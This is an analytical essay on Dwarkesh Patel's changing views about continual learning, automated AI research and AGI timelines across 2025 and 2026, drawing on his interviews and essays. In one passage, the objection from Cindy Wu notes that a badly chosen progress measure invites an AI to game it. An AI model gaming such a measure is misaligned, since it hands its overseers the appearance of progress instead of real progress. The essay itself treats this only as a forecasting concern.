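Between September and November 2025, Patel discussed his argument about continual learning with three guests who had helped create modern AI and who each thought language models lacked something basic. He defended the models against Richard Sutton and argued with Andrej Karpathy, mainly about economic growth. A week after his conversation with Ilya Sutskever, he reused parts of it in an essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

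### Sutton and the value of imitation

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. He thinks language models are a dead end because they learn from what people have said and not from the results of their own actions. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel argued that imitating people is a good place to start. A pretrained model gets some answers right, so developers can then train it on the results of its own attempts, as they did to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel accepted that an AI with human or even animal intelligence would need continual learning, an ability he said every mammal has and AI systems lack. Sutton added that the world is too big for developers to teach a model everything in advance, because they can't anticipate a particular worker's company or what its clients like. Patel made much the same argument in December.

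On 4 October, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) said he now understood Sutton much better but still thought Sutton drew too sharp a line between imitation and experience. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, since pretraining in effect rewards a model for each good guess. He granted that the model learns only what a person would probably have written. But he thought it mattered more that a model pretrained this way could then learn from real results, and that nobody knew how to train one from scratch to solve Olympiad problems.

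He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but without which no civilization could have got from water wheels to solar panels. Patel also pointed out that AlphaGo, which began with human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which used none, were both superhuman, though AlphaZero was better. The Go example shows that a system that starts from human data can still become superhuman, but Go has a clear winner, and the method may not work for jobs that don't.

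Patel accepted part of Sutton's criticism. A model that learns only whether its final answer was right gets at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. People also learn from everything they notice along the way. The model averages a full bit per attempt only when it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits.

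In June, Patel had seen no obvious way to add continual learning to language models. He now suggested that developers could let a model fine-tune itself whenever it chose to, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing well. His researcher friends had told him that the simplest version, fine-tuning the model on everything it sees, didn't work very well. He called himself "genuinely agnostic" about such methods but wouldn't have been surprised if they basically replicated continual learning, since in-context learning had appeared without anyone designing it. He also expected language models to reach AGI before any system of the kind Sutton wanted, and then to build successors that followed Sutton's ideas.

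### Karpathy and the missing estimate

Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's self-driving team, told Patel in October that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work like employees. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year or fifty. He said he had "no prior" about whether continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years. Four months earlier he had given it even odds by 2032, and about six weeks later he would suggest 5 to 10 years, so he probably held both estimates loosely. Karpathy's estimate was also based on intuition, from about fifteen years of watching other people's predictions.

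Patel told Karpathy that in his June trials he had put "a bunch of good examples in context", which the June essay didn't mention, and that perhaps he should have tried fine-tuning. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried examples, fine-tuning and retrieval (having software look up relevant material) to get models to write good flashcards, and was never satisfied with the results. These failures are further evidence that the tools were weak, but they also count against Patel's explanation, because good examples in the prompt supply some of the memory he thought the models were missing.

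He also offered a calculation to explain why models seem much more intelligent within a session than their slow learning in training would suggest. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights could store about 0.07 bits for each token it read. During a session, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed with the general idea and compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning, though, because 320 kilobytes is the space the model uses to process a token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of new information.

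Their main disagreement was about growth. Karpathy expected AI to blend into the economy's usual 2% annual growth, as computers and mobile phones had. Patel thought real AGI would be different because it would amount to billions of extra workers. He compared them to smart, experienced immigrants, who work out for themselves how to fit into the economy. He also pointed out that annual growth had already risen tenfold during the Industrial Revolution, from about 0.2% to 2%, and that places like Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by 10% or more a year for decades. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz didn't think Karpathy's position on this was defensible.

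In December, Patel repeated the comparison with immigrants, this time quoting the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He also reused Karpathy's term "cognitive core" for a model that keeps the ability to think but not most of its memorized facts.

### Sutskever and the question of what to scale

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel remarked that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would suggest. Sutskever suspected that developers were designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the published tests. Patel thought they could either keep adding more varied tasks or find a method that lets a model practise one thing and get better at others. He then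 put Sutskever's own question back to him: "What are we scaling?" Patel said that pretraining had followed a relationship almost like a law of physics, and that he knew of nothing similar for later methods.

All of these points reappear in the December essay, whose first heading is "What are we scaling?" But Patel questioned one of Sutskever's comparisons. Sutskever had compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and ends up with a worse career than a gifted student who practises for 100. Patel asked what the gifted student had been doing before those 100 hours, and suggested that pretraining might be 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets for free.

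Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* summarizes Sutskever's idea that AI learners would work throughout the economy and pool their skills, bringing rapid growth even without recursive self-improvement. Patel had described the same idea in June, so he didn't get it from the interview.

### Why teach a model to use Excel?

Patel published his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 2 December. It begins with a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon and are also excited about reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. AI companies were paying a whole supply chain of firms to build practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or construct a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, this work is pointless. If they won't, Patel argued, AGI isn't imminent. (Labelbox, a sponsor of all three interviews, sells such environments.)

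He thought robotics showed the problem most clearly. A person with very little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, and a human-like learner would largely solve robotics. Because no such learner exists, companies have to send people into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry. Patel also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared spending billions of dollars on experts' worked examples to building the expert systems of an earlier era, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning into software by hand. Millidge had moved slightly toward longer timelines because of it.

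The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggested. If an Excel environment cost $1 million and brought in $2 million of extra revenue a year, it would pay for itself in six months, so a company that expected human-like learners in two years would still buy it. The purchase would show only that the company didn't expect them within months. Patel had also cited OpenAI's hiring of people from Wall Street to produce training data. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site similarly objected that OpenAI probably wanted a specialized product to sell to rich customers, and that this revealed little about how it expected to reach AGI.

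In answer to one version of this objection, Patel agreed that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once, in training, instead of having every copy learn them separately. But he thought people underestimated how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to one company, which developers can't teach in advance.

Another reader asked whether training skill by skill might lead to continual learning. Pretraining on varied text had produced in-context learning, so practice in enough varied environments might teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training. If they do, Patel's dilemma fails, because the companies would be developing a human-like learner by the method he called pointless. The reader thought this could easily take another 5 to 10 years, so Patel could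 still be right about the timing even if he was wrong about the method.

### Could AI researchers who can't learn invent learning?

People who expected an intelligence explosion within five years had told Patel that developers could use reinforcement learning to make a superhuman AI researcher, then run a million copies of it to solve continual learning. Patel compared this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would find the algorithm for AGI, which humans had been trying to find for the better part of a century. He added that a company planning to automate Sutskever wouldn't need to teach its model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

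The best reply came in a long comment defending *AI 2027*, and was much the same as Kokotajlo's in June. The commenter argued that the AI researchers wouldn't need a sudden insight into learning, because they would "just have to accelerate the usual process" of research, and suggested that they might compress the last 5 to 15 years of work into one to three years.

Those figures imply research about five times as fast as usual. Patel now estimated that human-level continual learning would take 5 to 10 more years of ordinary research. If that is right and the speedup begins after two years, the remaining 3 to 8 years of research would take 7 to 19 months, and the ability would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

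Patel's joke doesn't refute this argument, because an AI can be useful in research without having the ability it is helping to develop. His doubts were more reasonable about the coding agents of 2025. Karpathy had just told him that agents were little help in writing nanochat, his compact program for building a chatbot, because they kept treating his code as if it were written the usual way. An agent that is good only at familiar code won't speed up original research fivefold. Within a year, Patel had changed his mind about automated research.

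### Slow adoption and the biologist's slides

Patel disagreed with people who attribute AI's small economic effect to the years businesses take to adopt any new technology. He called this explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. He argued that an AI equal to a human worker would be easier to take on than a person because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, whereas a company could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. He wrote that AI companies' revenues were four orders of magnitude lower than the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year.

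The gap was smaller than that, at three orders of magnitude. In a January podcast episode, 80,000 Hours (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $30 trillion in wages. Revenue had grown almost fivefold in a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gap would close in a little over four years. Growth that fast probably wouldn't last, but low revenue in 2025 was poor evidence that high revenue was far off.

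A reader objected that slow adoption is a good explanation for agents that are capable but unreliable. Anthropic had to do serious engineering to turn its model into Claude Code. If nobody had done that work, the reader wrote, Patel would have been arguing that the best models were useless for coding. Models might seem useless in other jobs only because nobody had yet built the right software around them.

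At a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher, Patel asked the biologist what she thought AI would struggle with. She described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel thought it was possible but not worth it, because someone would have to build a training pipeline for the way her lab prepares its slides, another for her next small task, and so on for the hundred things a day that take judgement. He argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a pipeline to teach them each task.

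The commenter defending *AI 2027* answered that AIs could build the pipelines. A large group of AI agents might notice that they were bad at some skill, put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work on training for it, and update the model. Like Douglas in May, the commenter thought that thousands of copies practising at once would make up for slow learning. But the commenter admitted that this fails for a skill like winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

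The commenter's method has the same problem in the biologist's lab, on a smaller scale. Thousands of copies of the model could study macrophages in general, but her lab produces a limited number of slides, just as Patel's podcast produces a limited number of clips. The method would work best for skills that many workplaces share. For other skills, the model would have to learn from a few examples, perhaps within a session. The commenter also thought this kind of learning might become good enough.

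### Impressive on one schedule, useful on another

Patel summed up the year by writing that models were getting "more impressive" as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but "more useful" only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. 80,000 Hours quoted the line to describe the growing gap between AI demonstrations and everyday work.

The same 80,000 Hours episode contains evidence against Patel's claim. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters who were mostly bullish about AI had predicted models' test scores about correctly on average. But they expected the three companies' annual revenue rate to reach $16 billion, a little over half the actual figure. If revenue is a measure of usefulness, models became useful faster than even the optimists had predicted. Patel could reply that the spending was concentrated in coding. He had told Karpathy that coding dominated AI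 companies' revenue apart from chatbots, although a general intelligence ought to be taking over small tasks from accountants and consultants too. His claim therefore described office work outside programming fairly well but AI as a business poorly.

He also defended moving the goalposts for AGI. He wrote that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Since it couldn't, he concluded that jobs require more than he had realized. He suggested defining AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected that in 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that something else would turn out to be missing. This is a sensible way to learn from a failed prediction, but a forecaster who infers every year that something must still be missing will be right until AGI arrives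 and will have no warning of it.

Patel thought people were disappointed in AI partly because they compared it with an average person. In knowledge work, the best people produce a very large share of the value, so a model that matches the median worker is worth less than its test scores suggest. For the same reason, he expected people to underestimate the effect of models once they matched the best workers.

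### What a millionfold increase would take

Patel's remaining objection was to forecasts that assumed reinforcement learning would improve as predictably as pretraining had. In pretraining, the loss followed a power law over many orders of magnitude of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by a similar proportion. No one had published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning. Patel quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had pieced together OpenAI's charts to estimate that an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Patel had cited for the largest training runs, that increase would take about ten years.

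In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours cautioned that Ord's millionfold figure might be too high because it was based on a small amount of data from early reasoning models. Several AI researchers had also objected to judging reinforcement learning by its efficiency. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they had to think, while newer ones often handled tasks that take hours. A method that makes previously impossible tasks possible can matter a great deal for automating research even if it uses computing power inefficiently.

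### A gradual arrival

In December, Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning had since GPT-3. He predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

That range runs from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. Its midpoint, mid-2033, is only slightly later than 2032, the year by which he had given even odds in June. For AGI itself he wrote "the next decade or two", which suggests some time between 2035 and 2045, though he could also have meant any time before 2045. He gave no probabilities.

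His view of what would happen once a model could learn on the job had changed more than his dates. In June he had thought that such a model might quickly become a superintelligence. Now he expected that the first company to make progress on the problem would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would figure out how the new feature worked and copy it. He also expected diminishing returns from experience. The first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

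One reader agreed about consultants but not about AI research, where even the billionth copy might discover something new and important. The reader also thought fully automating a researcher's job would be worth far more than automating 90% or 99% of it, since people would no longer slow down the rest. If so, gradual progress in continual learning could still have a sudden effect when AI took over the last part of the work. Patel remained "explosively bullish" about the long term, as he put it in the essay's subtitle.

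### Did he lead the change of mood?

Patel was one of many people who doubted short timelines by the end of 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had made many people expect AGI very soon, and in January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build it, but forecasts lengthened again in the second half of the year. On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines by one or two years after correcting its model to reflect that improvements in AI get harder to find.

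80,000 Hours mostly attributes the longer forecasts to technical results. Training models to reason about mathematics and code mostly hadn't made them good at messier tasks, such as organizing an event, though people had hoped it would. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and companies couldn't keep increasing that time at the same rate without far more chips. Some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer. These findings would have lengthened many forecasts even without Patel's writing about his podcast tools.

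His June essay, though, came out before the shift toward longer timelines that 80,000 Hours dates to the second half of the year. It rested on his own trials and the lack of continual learning, not on the costs of reasoning models. By December he was using other people's arguments, which he credited to Ord, Millidge and Byrnes, but his estimate for continual learning had hardly changed. The Metaculus forecast was earlier than his June date of 2032 at the start of the year and later than it at the end, so forecasters moved toward his view more than he moved toward theirs, even allowing for the different milestones.

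It's hard to tell how much he influenced them. 80,000 Hours lists two of his essays and two of his episodes among its sources and names continual learning as one of the long-standing worries that became more prominent that year. He may have had more influence as a host. Fortune (2025) called the Karpathy interview "widely shared" and reported Karpathy's view that AGI was at least a decade away, a more quotable forecast than any Patel had made himself.

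## His return to shorter timelines in 2026

Patel began 2026 with much the same case he had made in December. In his November 2026 essay, he recalled that earlier in the year he would probably have placed superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He wrote that he had changed his mind in the previous three months, or since about mid-August, but his essays and interviews show that one part of his case had started to weaken by June.

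### An editor with six months' experience

In February, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked in what year he would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed that this was one to three years away, at roughly even odds.

Amodei didn't think the AI would need the six months. He said it could look at Patel's earlier interviews, study the history of the edits, read what viewers wrote on Twitter and ask the staff questions, but it still lacked reliable control of a computer. Patel answered that this wouldn't be enough. He now rated models 7 out of 10 at finding clips in a transcript, up from the 5 he had given them for his podcast tasks eight months earlier, but he still couldn't help them improve as he would an employee.

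Amodei's counterexample was programming. Anthropic's engineers rarely complained that Claude Code hadn't worked at the company for a year, because it could read the whole codebase at the start of a session and learn in minutes what takes a new employee months. Patel replied that a codebase is a kind of external memory and that few other jobs have one. He defended his view of video editing well, but in doing so conceded that a model may not need continual learning where the knowledge for a job is already written down. Much of AI research fits that description, since it consists of code, experimental logs and published papers, though Patel did not draw that conclusion in February.

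He was also unconvinced that AI was speeding up AI research. He cited METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers using AI worked more slowly but thought they were working faster, and said that the number of lines of code AI had written did not measure productivity. He asked why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept "shifting around the podium every few months" if the best coding model helped its owner build the next one. Amodei estimated that coding models were making Anthropic 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before, and said that the speedup had only just begun to matter.

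Patel remained "a bit skeptical" that AI would hugely change the world without the ability to learn on the fly. Mowshowitz called him "remarkably obsessed with continual learning" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

### A question he reopened in June

In June, Patel again discussed how little models learn from each example. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel called this close to a millionfold difference. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and one million for a model trained on 200 trillion.

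Larger models learn more from each token, so a reader might expect the gap to close as models grow. Patel used the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to hundreds of training runs, to argue that it won't. In the formula, a model's loss L depends on its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides computing power efficiently between weights and data, the middle term is about 0.8 times the last one. In an infinitely large model the middle term disappears, so the last term could be 1.8 times as large without raising the loss. Because the last term changes slowly with D, such a model would need less data by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounded to 10. He concluded that humans must be on a different curve altogether.

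He thought this often didn't matter for common office tasks, because a developer can spread the cost of very inefficient training over billions of sessions. Other jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies planned to handle such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

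In December, Patel had called almost exactly this plan "super implausible". Now he treated it as an open question and promised to answer it in a later essay. He complained that people either dismissed the idea of AIs speeding up AI progress or "just assume that God pops out the other end". He stopped ruling out the plan about two months before the period when he says he changed his mind.

### Skills that a model can practise a thousand times

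Later that month, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel tried to explain why computer use was improving more slowly than coding. A program can check the results of both. But a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, and because they all start from the same place, the differences between their attempts show which actions led to success. Nobody can send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Patel called the property that computer use lacks "grindability". Building a company, winning a court case and running an election campaign lack it too, and he thought a model could get good at them only by learning from scarce experience.

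He didn't apply this test to AI research in the essay, but most AI research would pass it. An experiment in training a small model is a program that developers can run on their own machines, copy, and rerun with one change. Patel brought up an example a few days later in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Karpathy had written a short program that trains a language model, then let AI agents modify it and keep any change that made training faster. Eric Jang, who had tried something similar with a Go program, found the agents very good at running an experiment but bad at abandoning dead ends, which Patel expected to change.

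The essay on learning at work also gave a much earlier date than any he had given before. Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a full week, get a thumbs up, and have what it learned that week added to its weights. The method he described, on-policy self-distillation, uses the model with the whole week in its context as a teacher and the original model as a student. The developer trains the student to match the teacher's predictions token by token. The student learns the lessons of the week without memorizing the transcript, and nobody has to build an automatic check of the work.

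In December, he had thought human-level continual learning might be 5 to 10 years away. A first working version in eighteen months is a different milestone, and he listed serious obstacles to it. Changing the weights still took so much data that products that learned from use, such as the coding tool Cursor's autocomplete, used more than 400 million requests a day to teach the model one thing. None yet learned different things for different customers. But he now had a specific method in mind.

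### Sanderson and the moving goalposts

An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed on a plane, and Patel accepted this as the kind of discovery he had been asking about since 2023. He told Sanderson that he was "totally moving the goalpost" and suggested that the next tests should be whether AI can pose interesting problems and invent concepts that unify fields. These abilities would be hard to train for because the value of a new concept can take a long time to become clear. Mathematicians took about a century to settle on the value of group theory, the study of symmetry that grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations.

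He also asked whether an AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many of the tasks people are paid for. Sanderson said it depended on the solution, and used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open, as an example. If the proof came from noticing a link between two known fields, it would show little about office work, because missing such links isn't what makes an AI a poor video editor. If the proof needed a whole new theory, Sanderson would be surprised if the same ability didn't show up elsewhere in the economy. Patel thought an AI able to solve such a problem would at least have transformative effects, even if it couldn't do every office job.

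Patel still doubted the shortest timelines. He said people were talking about recursive self-improvement within a year, "and we can't get these things to write good flashcards". In August he published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which repeats the saxophone analogy and his case against relying on written notes.

One of its predictions reverses one he made in December, when he expected rivals to copy the first company to make progress on continual learning. He now expected being ahead to be more valuable, because the best model would attract the most use, learn the most from it and improve further. A customer who switched to another company would also lose the equivalent of an employee with months of experience.

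### Recursive self-improvement on the podcast

In the November essay, Patel credited his change of mind partly to debating the question "both on and off the podcast". One of his opponents in 2026 was Greenblatt, who had argued in 2025 that AI would probably automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as people. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* describes their episode as a debate about recursive self-improvement.

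On 11 September, Patel published the discussion between Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill about how close recursive self-improvement was. Its subtitle is a quotation, "We're nowhere near the ceiling." Patel's December essay had quoted Millidge in support of longer timelines.

Patel's interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, followed six days later. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) says they discussed the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and what the explosion of progress in mathematics implied for automated AI research. Patel built his November essay around this comparison between mathematics and AI research. He had started making it by June, when he opened his interview with Sanderson by saying that mathematics would show what was coming in other fields. His best example changed from a disproved conjecture in geometry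 in June to a Millennium Prize problem by September.

### Mathematics as a preview

Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November. He thanked three people, including *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, for working with him on large parts of it. Patel predicts that within a couple of years, and possibly within months, AIs will be as good as the best humans at AI research. He expects them to then fit so much progress into a single year that by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

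He based the argument on how fast AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 models solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though observers could still say that those problems had been neglected or that similar solutions were already in print. Then an OpenAI system solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours.

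Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find new fields to explore. Patel argued that if Ord was right, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability, so a great deal of progress must be possible without them.

He thought this mattered more for AI research than for mathematics because the two fields have different goals. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely for the ideas that come out of proving it, so a machine that settles thousands of conjectures without producing new concepts gives them only part of what they want. An AI company mainly wants cheaper training or a smarter model, and it will use a change that works even if nobody can explain why. Patel added that fifteen years of progress in deep learning had needed little new theory. Most of it, in his view, came from persistence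 and borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields, and current AIs are unusually good at both.

His example was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time, which made them slow to train and prone to losing track of distant words. Attention lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of the text. Before 2017, many researchers had seen it as a way to train on many words at once and carry information across long passages. Douglas had persuaded Patel that someone could have developed the transformer from existing ideas two years sooner.

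The example depends on hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other promising combinations of ideas, most of which would have failed. A person who can test only a few has to guess well. But the larger of the two original transformers took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so a system able to run thousands of trials of that size could have found the design by trying most of the combinations. An idea that shows its value only in the largest training runs would be much harder to find this way.

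In a follow-up on 24 November, Patel said he expected the compressed year to contain as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so he was predicting about six years of progress in one.

That is a stronger claim than sixfold faster research. If the computing power for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the rate Patel had cited in 2025, it increased about 4,000-fold over the six years, but it would grow only fourfold in a single year. Automated researchers would therefore have to match six years of better methods and also find savings large enough to replace a thousandfold increase in computing power. In June 2025, Patel had expected progress to slow after 2030 for lack of computing power, but his new forecast requires much faster progress while computing power grows far less.

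### METR's three months inside Anthropic

Patel's main evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research was METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, eight days before his essay. After three months inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace on well-scoped tasks, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

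*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives METR's estimate, which has substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's benchmark gains. The scores rose in a year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, so AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra year. In February, Amodei had estimated a speedup of 15% to 20%. If both figures are roughly right, AI's contribution grew several-fold in nine months, which is a good answer to the doubts Patel had raised with Amodei.

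The study has weaknesses that outsiders can't resolve. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to go public and stood to gain from appearing to accelerate, but still argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is under way.

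Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he later came to doubt them. His main doubt, given in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), was that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a big cause of faster progress, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. He thought the latter very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Using a model built by Greenblatt, he calculated that experimental compute growing at twice its usual rate would by itself speed up progress 1.24 times.

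He also doubted the reports of how much AI helped each researcher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup as high as 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold speedup to show that AI could explain most of the acceleration. He now calculated that, if that figure were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. He didn't think its researchers would agree.

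OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted this into a speedup of about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress, though he expected the true effect to be larger. It almost certainly is, because the question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 and so left out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Multiplying his figures for experimental compute and AI help gives an acceleration of about 1.4 times, near the bottom of METR's range, with AI responsible for less than half of it.

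The other two figures in Patel's essay show how much AI companies use their own models. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by coding agent use increased that use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude "led" more than 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

These are large changes in a short time, but a researcher can spend seven times as much on agents without getting seven times as much done. The share of work that Claude leads is closer to what Patel needed to show, although it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. In February he had refused to accept lines of code as a measure of productivity. By that standard, only METR's study of the models that came out of the research supports his conclusion directly.

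Tadepalli also returned to Patel's question about the podium, though without mentioning it. Google DeepMind had fallen so far behind by the spring that some analysts stopped counting it as a frontier lab, but its Gemini models were among the leaders again in November. If better internal models were driving progress at Anthropic and OpenAI, a company with weaker ones should have found it hard to catch up.

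### Can a program check AI research?

Patel's follow-up of 24 November answered objections from readers. Cindy Wu argued that he had skipped the hard part, because someone has to define a measure of progress before an AI can raise its score, and a badly chosen measure encourages cheating. She wrote that most of the work of making AGI was turning a vague goal into one that a machine can pursue without gaming it.

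Patel replied that AI research already has good measures. In pretraining, researchers try to reduce the loss, which a program can calculate exactly. He proposed other measures that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

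The loss is a strong example, and a researcher can measure it in small runs. The video game test is useful because it measures the ability Patel thinks models lack. The test with old texts is much less practical, since every attempt requires training a new model from scratch. None of these measures covers whether a model has good judgement about an interview, so the argument also depends on improvements in what researchers can measure carrying over to what they can't.

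Patel thought they would, because learning methods are general. Researchers designed the transformer to beat existing systems at translation, and it also proved good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful in many other areas. But in these examples, the methods spread to new fields once developers had data from those fields, which raises the other half of Wu's objection again.

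### Where would the data come from?

Patel's answer drew on his study with Jerry Han. They compared how much public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 had each contributed to better pretraining, and found that data explained more of the progress. The datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. Patel pointed out that machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so an automated researcher could do it too.

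This is a good answer for pretraining, but it doesn't cover the later stage of training, which Patel had described very differently in June. He wrote that each skill required at least hundreds of human experts to produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning, and that companies were hiring specialists for jobs as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files.

Forethought separates the amount of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning whether the data includes a skill at all. Filtering and synthetic text mostly improve quality. If a company has no record of how a good editor cuts an interview, its data lacks coverage, and filtering can't fix that. AI agents may reduce the work of collecting such records, and invertedpassion expects them to help with every step, starting with interviewing the experts. But someone still has to find the experts, and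 they reveal some of what they know only while working.

Automated researchers might get around this by inventing a method that needs very little data. Patel's forecast depends heavily on that possibility, because otherwise the year of compressed progress would involve a lot of waiting for people outside the AI companies.

### From research skill to everything else

A reader who had seen nothing like Patel's predictions in his daily use of AI doubted that superintelligence could be so near. Patel agreed with much of this, saying that AIs were still worse than people at almost everything and that it was "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could do all white-collar work. But his forecast only required AIs to excel at AI research.

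In response to the worry about narrowness, he argued that GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence but does basically everything far better than GPT-3. If a system that excels at research produces another improvement of that size within a year, he reasoned, the result should be generally capable in the way people are, and soon better than people at everything.

The comparison shows that progress has been broad, but not that another step of the same size would reach human level in every field, because the abilities that improved between GPT-3 and GPT-6 may not include the ones still missing. Nathan Lambert, who had dismissed the importance of continual learning in 2025, also expected rapid progress with limits. In October, he predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that within a few years models would be superhuman at the engineering behind large training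 runs (Lambert, 2026). He thought this would make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

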